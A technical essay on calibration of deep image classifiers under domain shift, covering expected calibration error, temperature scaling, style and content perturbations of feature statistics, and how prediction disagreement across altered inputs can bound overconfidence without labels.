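# Inconsistent predictions under style and content changes as a sign of overconfidence in deep classifiers

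## Overconfidence and calibration on unseen domains

A deep classifier is a neural network that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed list of classes and gives a probability for that choice. Suppose an engineer trains one on photographs, paintings and cartoons of seven kinds of object, then gives it a pencil sketch of a horse. The classifier predicts "dog" with a probability of 97%. The engineer then changes only the sketch's texture statistics, which are the averages and spreads of the network's early features and reflect drawing style more than shape. When the engineer runs the rest of the network again, it predicts "horse".

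The animal in the drawing is the same, so the engineer can tell that at least one of the two answers is wrong without knowing the correct label. It is less clear what this implies about the 97%. The change of answer may be a sign that the classifier's probabilities on sketches are generally too high, or it may add nothing to what those probabilities already show. The question is whether disagreement between versions of an input reveals overconfidence, and whether it can predict how unreliable a classifier's probabilities will be on kinds of images absent from its training.

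*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) describes medical-imaging systems that send low-confidence images to a physician for review, so a confident mistake escapes the check. A single wrong answer at 97% confidence does not prove that a classifier is miscalibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier gets three in every hundred such predictions wrong, so miscalibration can only be detected over many predictions.

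### From scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ real numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest $p_k$, and that value is the confidence. For the sketch, logits of 6 for "dog", 2 for "horse" and 0 for each of the other five classes would give a confidence of 0.97. The margin, the difference between the two largest logits, would be 4.

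The formula does not include how often the classifier is right, and training links its output to accuracy only loosely. The usual training loss is the negative log-likelihood, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. This loss keeps falling as margins grow, even when the network already classifies every training image correctly. According to Penso, this is part of why neural networks became more accurate but also more overconfident than their predecessors, since they can overfit the loss without overfitting the classification error.

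A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% confidence are right. It is overconfident on a set of predictions if its average confidence exceeds its accuracy. Both definitions apply to sets of predictions, so the same network can be well calibrated on photographs and badly overconfident on sketches.

### Calibration error and its sign

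To measure calibration, a tester sorts labelled predictions into bins by confidence, say ten bins of width 0.1, and computes the average confidence and the accuracy within each. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, one point per bin. Points on the diagonal mean calibration, points below it overconfidence and points above it underconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $N$ predictions in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

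$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, 60 with a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80, and 40 with a confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.70. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.15 in the first group and 0.05 in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, is only 0.83 − 0.76 = 0.07, because the second group's underconfidence cancels part of the first group's overconfidence. The signed gap can never exceed the ECE in size, and the two are equal in size only when the gaps in all bins have the same direction.

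The example also shows that ECE depends on how predictions are binned. Putting all hundred predictions into one bin makes the calibration errors cancel, and the ECE drops to 0.07. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, name this dependence as a major limitation, along with sensitivity to small test sets. Papers differ in the number of bins and in whether the bins have equal width or hold equal numbers of predictions, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

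The bigger problem here is that ECE does not show whether confidence is too high or too low, while disagreement is supposed to indicate overconfidence. A high ECE among the predictions that change could equally reflect underconfidence, which does occur in real models. *RoboJev* (2026) presents a model that estimates the probability that a robot has completed its task. The model's ECE rose from 0.032 on one type of robot arm to 0.148 on unseen domains, and the reliability diagram shows that it often gave probabilities below the actual success rate. Some of the bins were sparse, and the model estimates the probability of success, not of a predicted class. Still, lowering confidence wherever ECE was high would have made many of those estimates worse.

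### Temperature scaling

The standard repair for a miscalibrated classifier is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 shrinks the differences between logits and lowers confidence, and a temperature below 1 does the reverse. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy never change. With $T = 2$, the classifier in the opening case would still label the sketch "dog", but with a confidence of 0.72 instead of 0.97.

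The engineer finds $T$ by minimising the negative log-likelihood on labelled validation data while keeping the network fixed. Because $T$ is the only parameter to fit, a modest validation set is enough. The method works well on images like those in the validation set. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) applied it to the convolutional network ConvNeXt and reduced the ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of images in a thousand classes.

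### Testing on a domain left out of training

A domain is a body of data with a common look or origin, such as photographs, or the scans from one hospital. Training and validation data come from source domains, so nobody can fit a calibration temperature on an unseen domain. Researchers imitate this with the leave-one-domain-out test, in which they train and calibrate a classifier on all but one domain of a multi-domain dataset, test it on the remaining domain, and repeat the procedure for each domain.

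The PACS dataset recurs throughout this literature. It is named after its four domains: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. It dates from 2017 and is still in use, for instance in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026). The style changes between domains, but the seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person) stay the same, which makes PACS well suited to studying how a change of style affects confidence.

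Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) ran the test on PACS with a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, in *Consistency-Guided Temperature Scaling Using Style and Content Information for Out-of-Domain Calibration*. Their own method fits the temperature so that predictions stay consistent across versions of an input. They also tried the ordinary temperature, fitted on source validation data, and one fitted on the held-out domain itself. The latter can't be used in practice, but it indicates how much a single temperature could achieve. In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) held out the same four domains with a larger network, ResNet-50. The first three columns below come from Choi and colleagues and the last two from Dong and colleagues. All values are ECE in per cent.

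| Held-out domain | ResNet-18, uncalibrated | ResNet-18, T from source | ResNet-18, T from held-out domain | ResNet-50, uncalibrated | ResNet-50, T from source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 22.3 | 20.9 |
| Art painting | 11.07 | 9.70 | 3.82 | 33.1 | 31.9 |
| Cartoon | 12.32 | 11.30 | 5.34 | 25.1 | 24.8 |
| Sketch | 14.62 | 14.21 | 4.07 | 23.1 | 23.4 |

On sketches, the temperature fitted on the source domain reduces calibration error by less than half a percentage point in the smaller network and slightly increases it in the larger one. The temperature fitted on sketches reduces it by more than ten points. A single temperature can therefore correct most of the miscalibration, at least by this measure, but it is hard to find without labelled sketches.

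Choi and colleagues started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, which consists largely of photographs, so a held-out photo domain was hardly unseen for their model. This probably explains part of their model's very low ECE in the photo row. The gap between 1.30% and 22.3% on nominally the same test also shows how much ECE depends on the network and its training, not just the domain.

### Why a temperature from the source domains fails

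Penso attributes the failure to a difference in accuracy between domains. A temperature fitted on source images matches confidence to accuracy on those images, but accuracy is lower on the unseen domain. The fitted temperature is therefore too low to correct the model's overconfidence there.

Dong and colleagues give the exact condition under which calibration carries over from one domain to another. They assume that the correct label for a given image does not depend on the domain. Accuracy at a given confidence level is then the same in both domains if and only if the images at that level have, on average, the same true probability of being classified correctly. Contrary to a common assumption, a shift in the data therefore need not harm calibration. In their illustration, the input is a single number $X$, centred on −0.5 in one domain and on 0.5 in the other, and both the confidence and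 the true probability depend only on the absolute value of $X$. At a confidence of 0.75, the classifier is right half the time in both domains, so it is equally miscalibrated in each.

Sketches presumably break the condition. At a confidence of 0.97, a classifier may be right on nearly all source images but on perhaps seven in ten sketches. A temperature that suits the source images then leaves it overconfident on sketches, and one that suits the sketches makes it underconfident on source images. To do better without labels, a method needs a signal other than confidence that separates the two groups. One candidate is disagreement between the classifier's predictions on different versions of an image.

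### Recent classifiers under domain shift

Most of the evidence for widespread overconfidence comes from networks of the late 2010s. Roschewitz and colleagues updated this evidence with 420 models on eight classification tasks, under realistic changes of scanner, hospital population, location and image type. Models fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks pre-trained on broad collections of data) were consistently better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch. After comparing models of different sizes, the researchers attributed this to pre-training rather than size. Calibration after training still helped the fine-tuned models. For single models, the most reliable improvement came from adding some images unrelated to the task, here photographs of textures, to the data used to fit the calibrator. With that addition, plain temperature scaling did at least as well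 as a method designed for shifted data. Gains under shift often came with worse calibration on the original domain, as one would expect if the two domains need different temperatures.

Hekler and colleagues found that three models they class as current-generation (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images, where older networks were overconfident. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for the same classes, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051, while that of the newer three fell by 0.022 to 0.037. The shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in both groups, but in the newer models this reduced ECE by cancelling some of their initial underconfidence. A temperature fitted on the original images can then worsen calibration, because for an underconfident model it is below 1 and raises confidence. On the two most severe levels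 of a set of artificially corrupted images, temperature scaling left EVA's ECE 0.018 and 0.034 higher than no calibration.

Pre-trained models can still be poorly calibrated on distant domains. Dong and colleagues report an ECE of 55.8% for ViT-L, a large vision transformer, on ImageNet-Sketch, and 53.7% after temperature scaling. Calibration on the original domain is also an unreliable guide to which correction method to choose. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked seven calibration methods by ECE on the original domain and again on shifted ones, for eight medical vision-language models. In retinal imaging, the two rankings were weakly or even negatively correlated for most of the models.

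### Ranking errors and being calibrated

Some of the later evidence concerns a different ability, telling correct predictions from wrong ones, which is measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. The score can be confidence or any other number assigned to each prediction, such as the share of versions that keep the original class. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, use the AUROC to compare these two kinds of score on one scale.

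A classifier's confidence can separate correct predictions from wrong ones and still be poorly calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. If a classifier is right half the time, with a confidence of 0.99 on every correct prediction and 0.98 on every wrong one, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.485. If it is right 70% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.70, its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is only 0.5. Evidence that disagreement identifies wrong predictions therefore does not show how large the gap between confidence and accuracy is, and a method that closes the gap on average may not help find the wrong predictions.

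Temperature scaling mostly affects calibration. Kalita and Singh write that it improves calibration without changing how confidence ranks predictions. The ranking is indeed fixed with two classes, since confidence then depends only on the margin between the logits, but with more classes the order of two images can flip. For example, one image might have one rival class with a logit 1 below the top and five others 20 below, while a second image has six rivals, all 3 below. At $T = 1$ their confidences are 0.73 and 0.77, so the second ranks higher. At $T = 2$ they are 0.62 and 0.43, so the first ranks higher.

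## How style and content are varied and disagreement is measured

In the opening example, the engineer changed a sketch's texture statistics inside the network without changing its shapes. This operation comes from research on restyling photographs as paintings. It separates style from content in the network's early features, so that a tester can change one and keep the other.

### Splitting a feature map

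A convolutional network first turns an image into a feature map, a stack of $C$ grids, or channels, with $H \times W$ numbers each. Every channel records how strongly one learned filter responds at each position in the image. One filter might respond to short brushstrokes, another to vertical edges. The mean and standard deviation of channel $c$ are

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} F_{c,h,w}, \qquad \sigma_c = \sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left(F_{c,h,w}-\mu_c\right)^2}$$

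Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation leaves the pattern of where in the image the filter responds more or less than usual. The whole feature map $F$ then splits into

$$F = \underbrace{\sigma(F)}_{\text{style}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{F-\mu(F)}{\sigma(F)}}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{\mu(F)}_{\text{style}}$$

Suppose a channel has four positions, with the values 2, 2, 6 and 6. Its mean is 4, its standard deviation is 2, and its content is −1, −1, 1 and 1. If another image has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 in that channel, the first image's content in the second image's style is 9, 9, 11 and 11. The filter now responds strongly everywhere, but still more at the last two positions than at the first two.

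Huang and Belongie (2017) introduced this exchange of statistics in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*. To test whether the statistics carry style, they trained restyling networks with instance normalisation, which standardises the channels of each image separately, and with batch normalisation, which standardises them over a batch of images. Networks with instance normalisation learned faster. This advantage persisted when all training images had the same contrast but shrank when they already had the same style, as expected if instance normalisation works by removing style.

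In a classifier, this holds only for the early layers. In *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) plotted the channel statistics of a ResNet, which processes an image in four successive blocks of layers. The four PACS domains formed separate clusters after the first block, but the statistics reflected the class after the last block. Mixing the statistics of different training images in the first three blocks raised average accuracy on held-out PACS domains from 79.5% to 82.8%, but also mixing them in the fourth block lowered it to 75.6%. Choi and colleagues accordingly change style and content after the first block.

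Even there, the split between style and content is imperfect. According to *Style Normalization and Restitution for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (2021), normalising the statistics away inevitably removes some information that helps to tell classes apart. The "style" in the formula therefore includes some evidence about the object.

### Versions in another style

Adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN) gives the content of image $i$ the style of image $j$:

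$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(F_i, F_j) = \sigma(F_j)\,\frac{F_i-\mu(F_i)}{\sigma(F_i)} + \mu(F_j)$$

The altered feature map can go straight into the classifier's remaining layers, which produce new logits, so the classifier doesn't need the decoder that Huang and Belongie trained to turn the features back into a picture. Choi and colleagues did this for every image of the held-out PACS domain, using one randomly chosen style from each of the three source domains, which gave four predictions per image including the original. For example, a sketch of a horse keeps its content and takes on the statistics of a photograph, a painting and a cartoon in turn. If the predictions match, the classifier is consistent across domains for that image.

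Zhou and colleagues blend two styles instead of exchanging them. The new mean is $\lambda\mu(F_i) + (1-\lambda)\mu(F_j)$, and they blend the standard deviations the same way. They draw the weight $\lambda$ from a distribution that mostly gives values near 0 or 1, so most blends are close to one of the two styles. Every style this method produces lies between two already in the batch.

Random noise removes that restriction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, replace the statistics with

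$$\mu' = \mu + \epsilon_\mu \Sigma_\mu, \qquad \sigma' = \sigma + \epsilon_\sigma \Sigma_\sigma, \qquad \epsilon_\mu, \epsilon_\sigma \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

where $\Sigma_\mu$ and $\Sigma_\sigma$ are the standard deviations of each statistic across the images in the batch. A channel whose mean varies widely between images gets a large shift, and a channel whose mean hardly varies gets a small one. This scaling matters. In *Modeling Uncertain Feature Representation for Domain Generalization* (2023), a follow-up to this method, training with noise of a fixed size made the network perform worse. The formula also has a gap, since nothing in it keeps $\sigma'$ positive. A negative draw would turn a channel's pattern upside down, which changes the content.

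Li and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues designed their methods to make training data more varied. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead apply noise to the statistics to measure consistency in networks that keep adapting to unlabelled test images. They make 20 versions of each image. They need no source images because they scale the noise to the spread of channel means in the current test batch. For vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, they apply the noise to the mean and standard deviation of the patch embeddings.

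### Versions with other content

Choi and colleagues also wanted predictions to stay consistent within a class, when the style is the same but the object differs in pose, shape or position. For this they keep the style of image $i$ and substitute the content of another image $j$ of the same class:

$$\sigma(F_i)\,\frac{F_j-\mu(F_j)}{\sigma(F_j)} + \mu(F_i) = \mathrm{AdaIN}(F_j, F_i)$$

This is the AdaIN formula with the two images exchanged. The "content-shifted version" of a sketched horse is a different horse, perhaps from a photograph, rendered in the sketch's style. Its prediction is compared with the one for the original sketch, which has the same class and style.

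To choose image $j$, the tester has to know the class of both images, which is possible on labelled validation data but not on unlabelled images from an unseen domain. Using the predicted class instead would tend to confirm mistakes, because a horse mistaken for a dog would be given the content of a dog. Differences in confidence are also harder to interpret than differences in class. If the classifier gives two horses different classes, at least one answer is wrong, but it may be right to be more confident about a horse in full view (95%) than about one half hidden by a fence (70%).

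Adding noise to the content requires no labels:

$$\sigma(F)\left(\frac{F-\mu(F)}{\sigma(F)} + \eta\right) + \mu(F), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2)$$

Choi and colleagues used this on test images, with noise variances $\tau^2$ of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Normalised content has a variance of 1 in every channel, so the standard deviation of their strongest noise is about 63% of the content's. They measured consistency by adding noise but fitted their temperature by substituting content. These operations are quite different, since random noise at every position does not resemble a natural change such as a horse turning its head. Evidence that sensitivity to noise goes with poor calibration therefore only indirectly supports comparing different images of a class.

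Nam and colleagues add noise as strong as the content itself and lower a classifier's confidence when its predictions stay the same. They reason that a classifier thatgives the same answer after so much damage must be relying on style. Choi and colleagues instead lower confidence when predictions change. Both approaches can be reasonable at different noise levels, since a good classifier should tolerate slight damage to the content but not its loss. Neither group's choice of noise levels shows how much damage a good classifier should tolerate.

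### Versions made from altered pixels

Other researchers alter the image before it enters the network, which works with any classifier. Kalita and Singh rotate the image by two degrees, raise brightness or contrast by 10%, add faint noise, blur it slightly, or compress it as a JPEG file. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, convert the image to greyscale or rotate it by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which requires no interpolation between pixels. Greyscale mostly affects style and rotation mostly affects where things are, but blur affects both style and content because it weakens texture and outlines.

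The size of a pixel change poorly predicts its effect on the classifier. Kalita and Singh measured both for convolutional networks with a newly trained last layer. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, JPEG compression changed the pixels about half as much as a brightness change did, but it altered 21.7% of predicted classes, compared with 2.8% for brightness. Faint noise altered 1.8% of predictions on STL-10, which has larger photographs, and 21.9% on small retinal scans. A two-degree rotation left the scans unchanged, so one of the six versions of each scan always agreed with the original. A consistency score therefore depends heavily on the chosen changes and on image resolution, and the same score can mean different things on different datasets.

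### Measures of disagreement

For the original image, let $z_k$ be the logits, $p_k$ the probabilities, $\hat{y}$ the predicted class and $\hat{p}$ the confidence. A superscript $(v)$ marks the same quantities for the altered versions $v = 1, \dots, V$, and the original is version 0.

Choi and colleagues use the variance of the logits. They compute the variance of each class's logit across all predictions, then average over the $K$ classes:

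$$\mathrm{LV} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{V+1}\sum_{v=0}^{V}\left(z_k^{(v)}-\bar{z}_k\right)^2$$

Here $\bar{z}_k$ is the average logit of class $k$. They sorted test images by this value and found higher calibration error among the images with higher values.

The agreement share is the fraction of versions that keep the original predicted class, and the mean change in confidence is the average absolute difference between the confidences:

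$$A = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}^{(v)}=\hat{y}\right], \qquad D = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\left|\hat{p}-\hat{p}^{(v)}\right|$$

Nam and colleagues use $A$ alone and call it style invariance. Kalita and Singh call it label stability and average it with $1-D$ to form a consistency score, $\tfrac{1}{2}A + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-D)$.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities of two predictions:

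$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p\,\|\,p^{(v)}\right) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log\frac{p_k}{p_k^{(v)}}$$

The KL divergence is zero only if the two predictions are identical, and it depends on their order. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and averages the KL divergences from each prediction to the midpoint between them. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey, lists both divergences and the absolute difference among the usual penalties for training networks to give the same output in different styles.

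Deng and colleagues introduced effective invariance, which combines agreement with confidence:

$$\mathrm{EI} = \begin{cases}\sqrt{\hat{p}\cdot\hat{p}^{(v)}} & \text{if } \hat{y}^{(v)}=\hat{y}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They average it over images and use it to predict a model's accuracy without labels.

The following example has three classes and three inputs, each paired with one altered version. For input A, the classifier predicts the same class on the altered version but with much less confidence. For input B, it predicts a different class with the same confidence. For input C, it is almost undecided on both the input and its altered version. High values of LV, $D$ and KL mean disagreement, while high values of $A$ and EI mean agreement.

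| Input | Logits, original → version | Confidence | LV | $A$ | $D$ | KL | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 1, 0) → (2, 1, 0) | 0.99 → 0.67 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| B | (2, 1, 0) → (1, 2, 0) | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |
| C | (0.4, 0, 0) → (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.43 → 0.38 | 0.003 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.40 |

Each measure gives a different ranking of the three inputs by consistency. Input B is the most consistent by change in confidence but the least consistent by agreement share, KL divergence and effective invariance. Input A is the least consistent by logit variance but the most consistent by effective invariance.

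Logit variance makes A look so unstable because it grows with the scale of the logits. Temperature scaling with $T = 2$ cuts every variance to a quarter without changing any predicted class. The variance also rises if one version of an image shifts every logit by the same amount, even though the softmax probabilities stay the same. Comparing logit variances between networks is therefore unreliable. Within one network, images with large logits can have larger variances, and large logits often come with high confidence. Sorting images by logit variance may therefore partly sort them by confidence.

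The agreement share does not reflect that A's confidence fell by a third. It is also coarse, since six versions allow only seven possible values, and it does not show which classes the disagreeing versions receive. *A³Rank* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a method for finding confident mistakes, compares the original class with the most common class among the versions. In the paper's illustration, the original prediction is class 1 and four versions receive classes 1, 2, 2 and 3. The agreement share is 0.25, and class 2, the most common class among the versions, is a likely alternative. If all three disagreeing versions had received class 2, the share would still be 0.25, but the case for class 2 would be much stronger.

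The change in confidence does not reflect B's switch of class, a flaw that Kalita and Singh acknowledge. Their combined score partly corrects for this, giving B 0.50 against 0.84 for A and 0.98 for C. One could also track the probability of the original class instead of the largest probability. For B, the original class's probability drops from 0.67 to 0.24.

KL divergence handles B well, but its ranking of A and B depends on which prediction comes first. Swapping the predictions raises A's divergence from 0.36 to 0.94 while B's stays at 0.42, so A becomes the less consistent input. KL divergence can also be tiny when a low-confidence prediction changes class. Going from logits of (0.1, 0, 0) to (0, 0.1, 0) switches the class with a divergence of only 0.003. The Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't depend on the order of the predictions, but it can still be small when they have low confidence.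 In a pair of cases that Deng and colleagues constructed, it was 0.076 for two confident predictions of the same class and 0.019 for two low-confidence ones, so the low-confidence pair appeared more consistent.

Effective invariance corrects this by penalising low confidence, but that is awkward for a study of overconfidence because the measure then depends partly on the confidence whose reliability is in doubt. When a version leaves the prediction unchanged, effective invariance equals the confidence, so a network that makes a stable mistake with 99% confidence scores 0.99, while one that makes the same mistake with 60% confidence scores 0.60.

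### Checking that versions keep their label

Disagreement is evidence of a mistake only if every version of the input has the same correct label. Rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees makes it a 9, so a classifier that changes its answer may be right. For some tasks the style itself determines the class, as *Batch-Instance Normalization for Adaptively Style-Invariant Neural Networks* (2018) notes for fashion attributes such as whether a garment is spotted. Changing texture statistics in these tasks could change the correct label.

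Changes to pixels are the easiest to check, because someone can look at the altered picture and see whether it still belongs to its original class. Kalita and Singh gave a vision-language model, which can describe images in words, 360 altered pictures and 60 unaltered ones without their labels, and it assigned all 420 to their original class. The altered pictures included 20 for each of the six changes on each of three photographic datasets. If they were a random sample, the overall share of altered pictures that no longer belong to their original class is probably below 1%, but the share for a single change on a single dataset could still be as high as 14%, because each combination had only 20 pictures. The check did not include the retinal scans, on which faint noise changed more than a fifth of predictions.

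Wei and colleagues instead assume that the classifier was trained on altered copies of images, each labeled the same as its original, and they alter test images in the same ways. It is therefore reasonable to expect the classifier's predictions for an image and its altered copies to agree, but this does not establish that a particular test image keeps its label when altered. Such training may also teach the classifier to repeat its mistakes across altered copies.

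Versions made inside the classifier can be viewed only if a decoder turns them into images. Li and colleagues did this with an existing style-transfer network, and the images show recognisable objects in new colours and textures. But that network's features are not the classifier's, so the images illustrate the kind of change without confirming what a particular version looks like.

Nam and colleagues check their versions by measuring how far an image's features lie from the centre of its class. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the class in each direction, and compare the original's distance with the average distance of its versions. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, adding noise to the style statistics changed this distance less than blending styles or randomly switching off parts of the network. It also changed the style more than either alternative, as intended.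 However, a small change in distance is weak evidence that the label still applies. A version could move to the opposite side of the class centre, towards another class, and remain at the same distance. The average could also stay the same if some versions move closer while others move away. And because the distance is computed from the classifier's own features, the check can miss a loss of content to which the classifier is already insensitive.

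Noise in the content is the hardest change to justify because it damages the features that are supposed to represent the object, whereas style changes are meant to leave the object intact. If the prediction for a sketched horse changes under strong noise, the classifier may have been unsure from the start, or the noise may have left too little of the horse to recognise.

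## What disagreement can prove about overconfidence

If every version of an input has the same correct label, disagreement between the predictions limits how many of them can be right. A tester can compare this limit with the classifier's confidence and sometimes prove overconfidence without any labels.

### A bound from the most common prediction

Take the predictions for one input and all its altered versions. A prediction is right only if it names the one correct class, so the accuracy over these predictions is the share that name that class. This can't exceed the top share $s$, which is the share of the most common class. With $\bar p$ for the mean confidence,

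$$\text{overconfidence} = \bar p - \text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \bar p - s$$

Suppose a classifier labels five versions of a picture dog, dog, dog, cat and wolf, each with a confidence of 0.9. The top share, for dog, is 0.6, so at most three of the five labels are right, and the classifier is overconfident by at least 0.3 on these predictions. The overconfidence is exactly 0.3 if the animal is a dog, 0.7 if it is a cat or a wolf, and 0.9 if it is a horse.

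The top share differs from the agreement share, which depends on the prediction for the original. If the original were the picture labelled "cat", the agreement share would be 0 because no other version would agree with it, but the top share would still be 0.6.

### From one image to a dataset

A positive bound for one image does not prove that the classifier is miscalibrated overall. Suppose a classifier labels five versions of each of 100 images, always with a confidence of 0.9. It gets one version wrong for each of 50 images and everything else right. Its accuracy is 0.9, so it is perfectly calibrated on this set. Yet each of those 50 images has a top share of 0.8, so the bound gives an overconfidence of at least 0.1 on them. A tester who looks only at images with disagreement selects for mistakes, which makes even a calibrated classifier look overconfident.

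Averaging over all the images avoids this problem. In the example, the mean top share is 0.9, the same as the mean confidence, so the bound is zero. Now suppose 20% of the images in a dataset have a top share of 0.6, the rest have a top share of 1, and the mean confidence is 0.97. The mean top share is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.92, so accuracy over the versions is at most 92% and the classifier is overconfident by at least 0.05. On a small dataset, a gap this size could be due to chance.

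A positive difference is also a lower bound on the ECE of the same predictions, because the ECE is never smaller than the size of the signed gap. This holds for any choice of bins, which is useful because the ECE depends so much on that choice.

Underconfidence on some images can hide overconfidence on others. If the 20% of images with a top share of 0.6 have a confidence of 0.9 and the rest have a confidence of 0.85, the mean confidence is 0.86. This is below the mean top share of 0.92, so the bound is negative and doesn't show any overconfidence. Applying the bound within confidence bins shows that the predictions at 0.9 are overconfident by at least 0.3, which contributes at least 0.06 to the ECE. Binning by confidence is valid because a calibrated classifier's accuracy matches its confidence at every confidence level. If the versions of an image fall into different bins, the tester has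 to calculate the top share separately within each bin.

### Related results in the literature

Several papers use the same kind of counting. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) starts from the observation that contradictory answers can't all be right, even when nobody knows the truth. This also applies to inputs that aren't altered copies of each other. For instance, a model that forecasts the 100 metres world record should not predict a slower time for a later year.

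*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) contains a version of the accuracy limit for two predictions per input. Two networks with the same error rate can disagree on at most twice that share of inputs, so their error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. The top share gives the same bound, since it is one half where the two predictions differ and 1 where they match.

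Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, prove a limit on accuracy for classifiers that, by design, give the same answer to any number of versions of an input, even when the correct label differs between versions. Such a classifier can be right on at most the versions with the most common correct label. In one of their examples, a pair of inputs with different labels makes up 70% of the data, split into 40% and 30%, so the classifier must get at least 30% of the data wrong. Swapping the roles of predictions and labels gives the limit used here, where the label stays the same and the predictions differ.

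*On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin and colleagues, 2025) extends that work to calibration and derives upper and lower bounds on ECE. The lower bound detects underconfidence, because it counts predictions whose confidence is below the lowest accuracy that a classifier of this kind could have. It can be very loose, and is only 0.001 in the paper's worked example. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) derives a different label-free bound, on a model's expected loss, by comparing the model with a second predictor instead of altering its inputs.

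### Agreement does not imply accuracy

When the classifier assigns every version the same class, the top share is 1 and the bound can't be positive. For example, if it labels all five versions "dog" with a confidence of 0.9, the bound is −0.1. But if the animal is a horse, all five answers are wrong and the actual overconfidence is 0.9.

Such stable mistakes are common in some tasks. Kalita and Singh found many on OCTMNIST, a dataset of small retinal scans, even when they retrained the whole network or trained one from scratch on the scans. Part of the cause was that class frequencies differed between the training and test data. Correcting for this removed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and average consistency. A classifier biased toward one disease can make the same mistake on every version of a scan, because a small rotation or change in brightness does not remove the bias.

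*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports that 1,213 of 2,014 language model errors, or 60%, were consistent when the researchers changed a question's wording but not its meaning. Consistency was still informative, since the odds of an error were about eight times higher among low-consistency answers. Different models also shared 159 consistent errors on a common set of questions, compared with about 45 expected if they had failed independently. This suggests that some questions cause several models to fail in the same way, in which case adding more versions of a question or more models would not expose the mistake.

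*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) tested error-detection methods for language models on inconsistent and consistent errors separately. The AUROC reached about 0.9 on inconsistent errors, but on consistent errors the best training-free method did no better than chance. An average over all errors therefore depends heavily on how many are consistent.

Making a classifier's predictions consistent does not guarantee calibration either. Berman and colleagues built a series of networks whose predictions stay the same under progressively more rotations of a galaxy image, which do not change the correct label. Accuracy rose with the number of rotations, especially on sharper images, but ECE varied widely and did not steadily fall.

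### Disagreement does not always imply overconfidence

If the five predictions dog, dog, dog, cat and wolf each have a confidence of 0.5, the bound is again −0.1. The classifier is inconsistent, but its confidence is modest, and it may even be underconfident. This case is likely to be common, since a change can more easily alter the predicted class when the margin is small. A measure of disagreement that ignores confidence can't distinguish this case from the one with a confidence of 0.9. Even the effective invariance of Deng and colleagues is zero in both cases.

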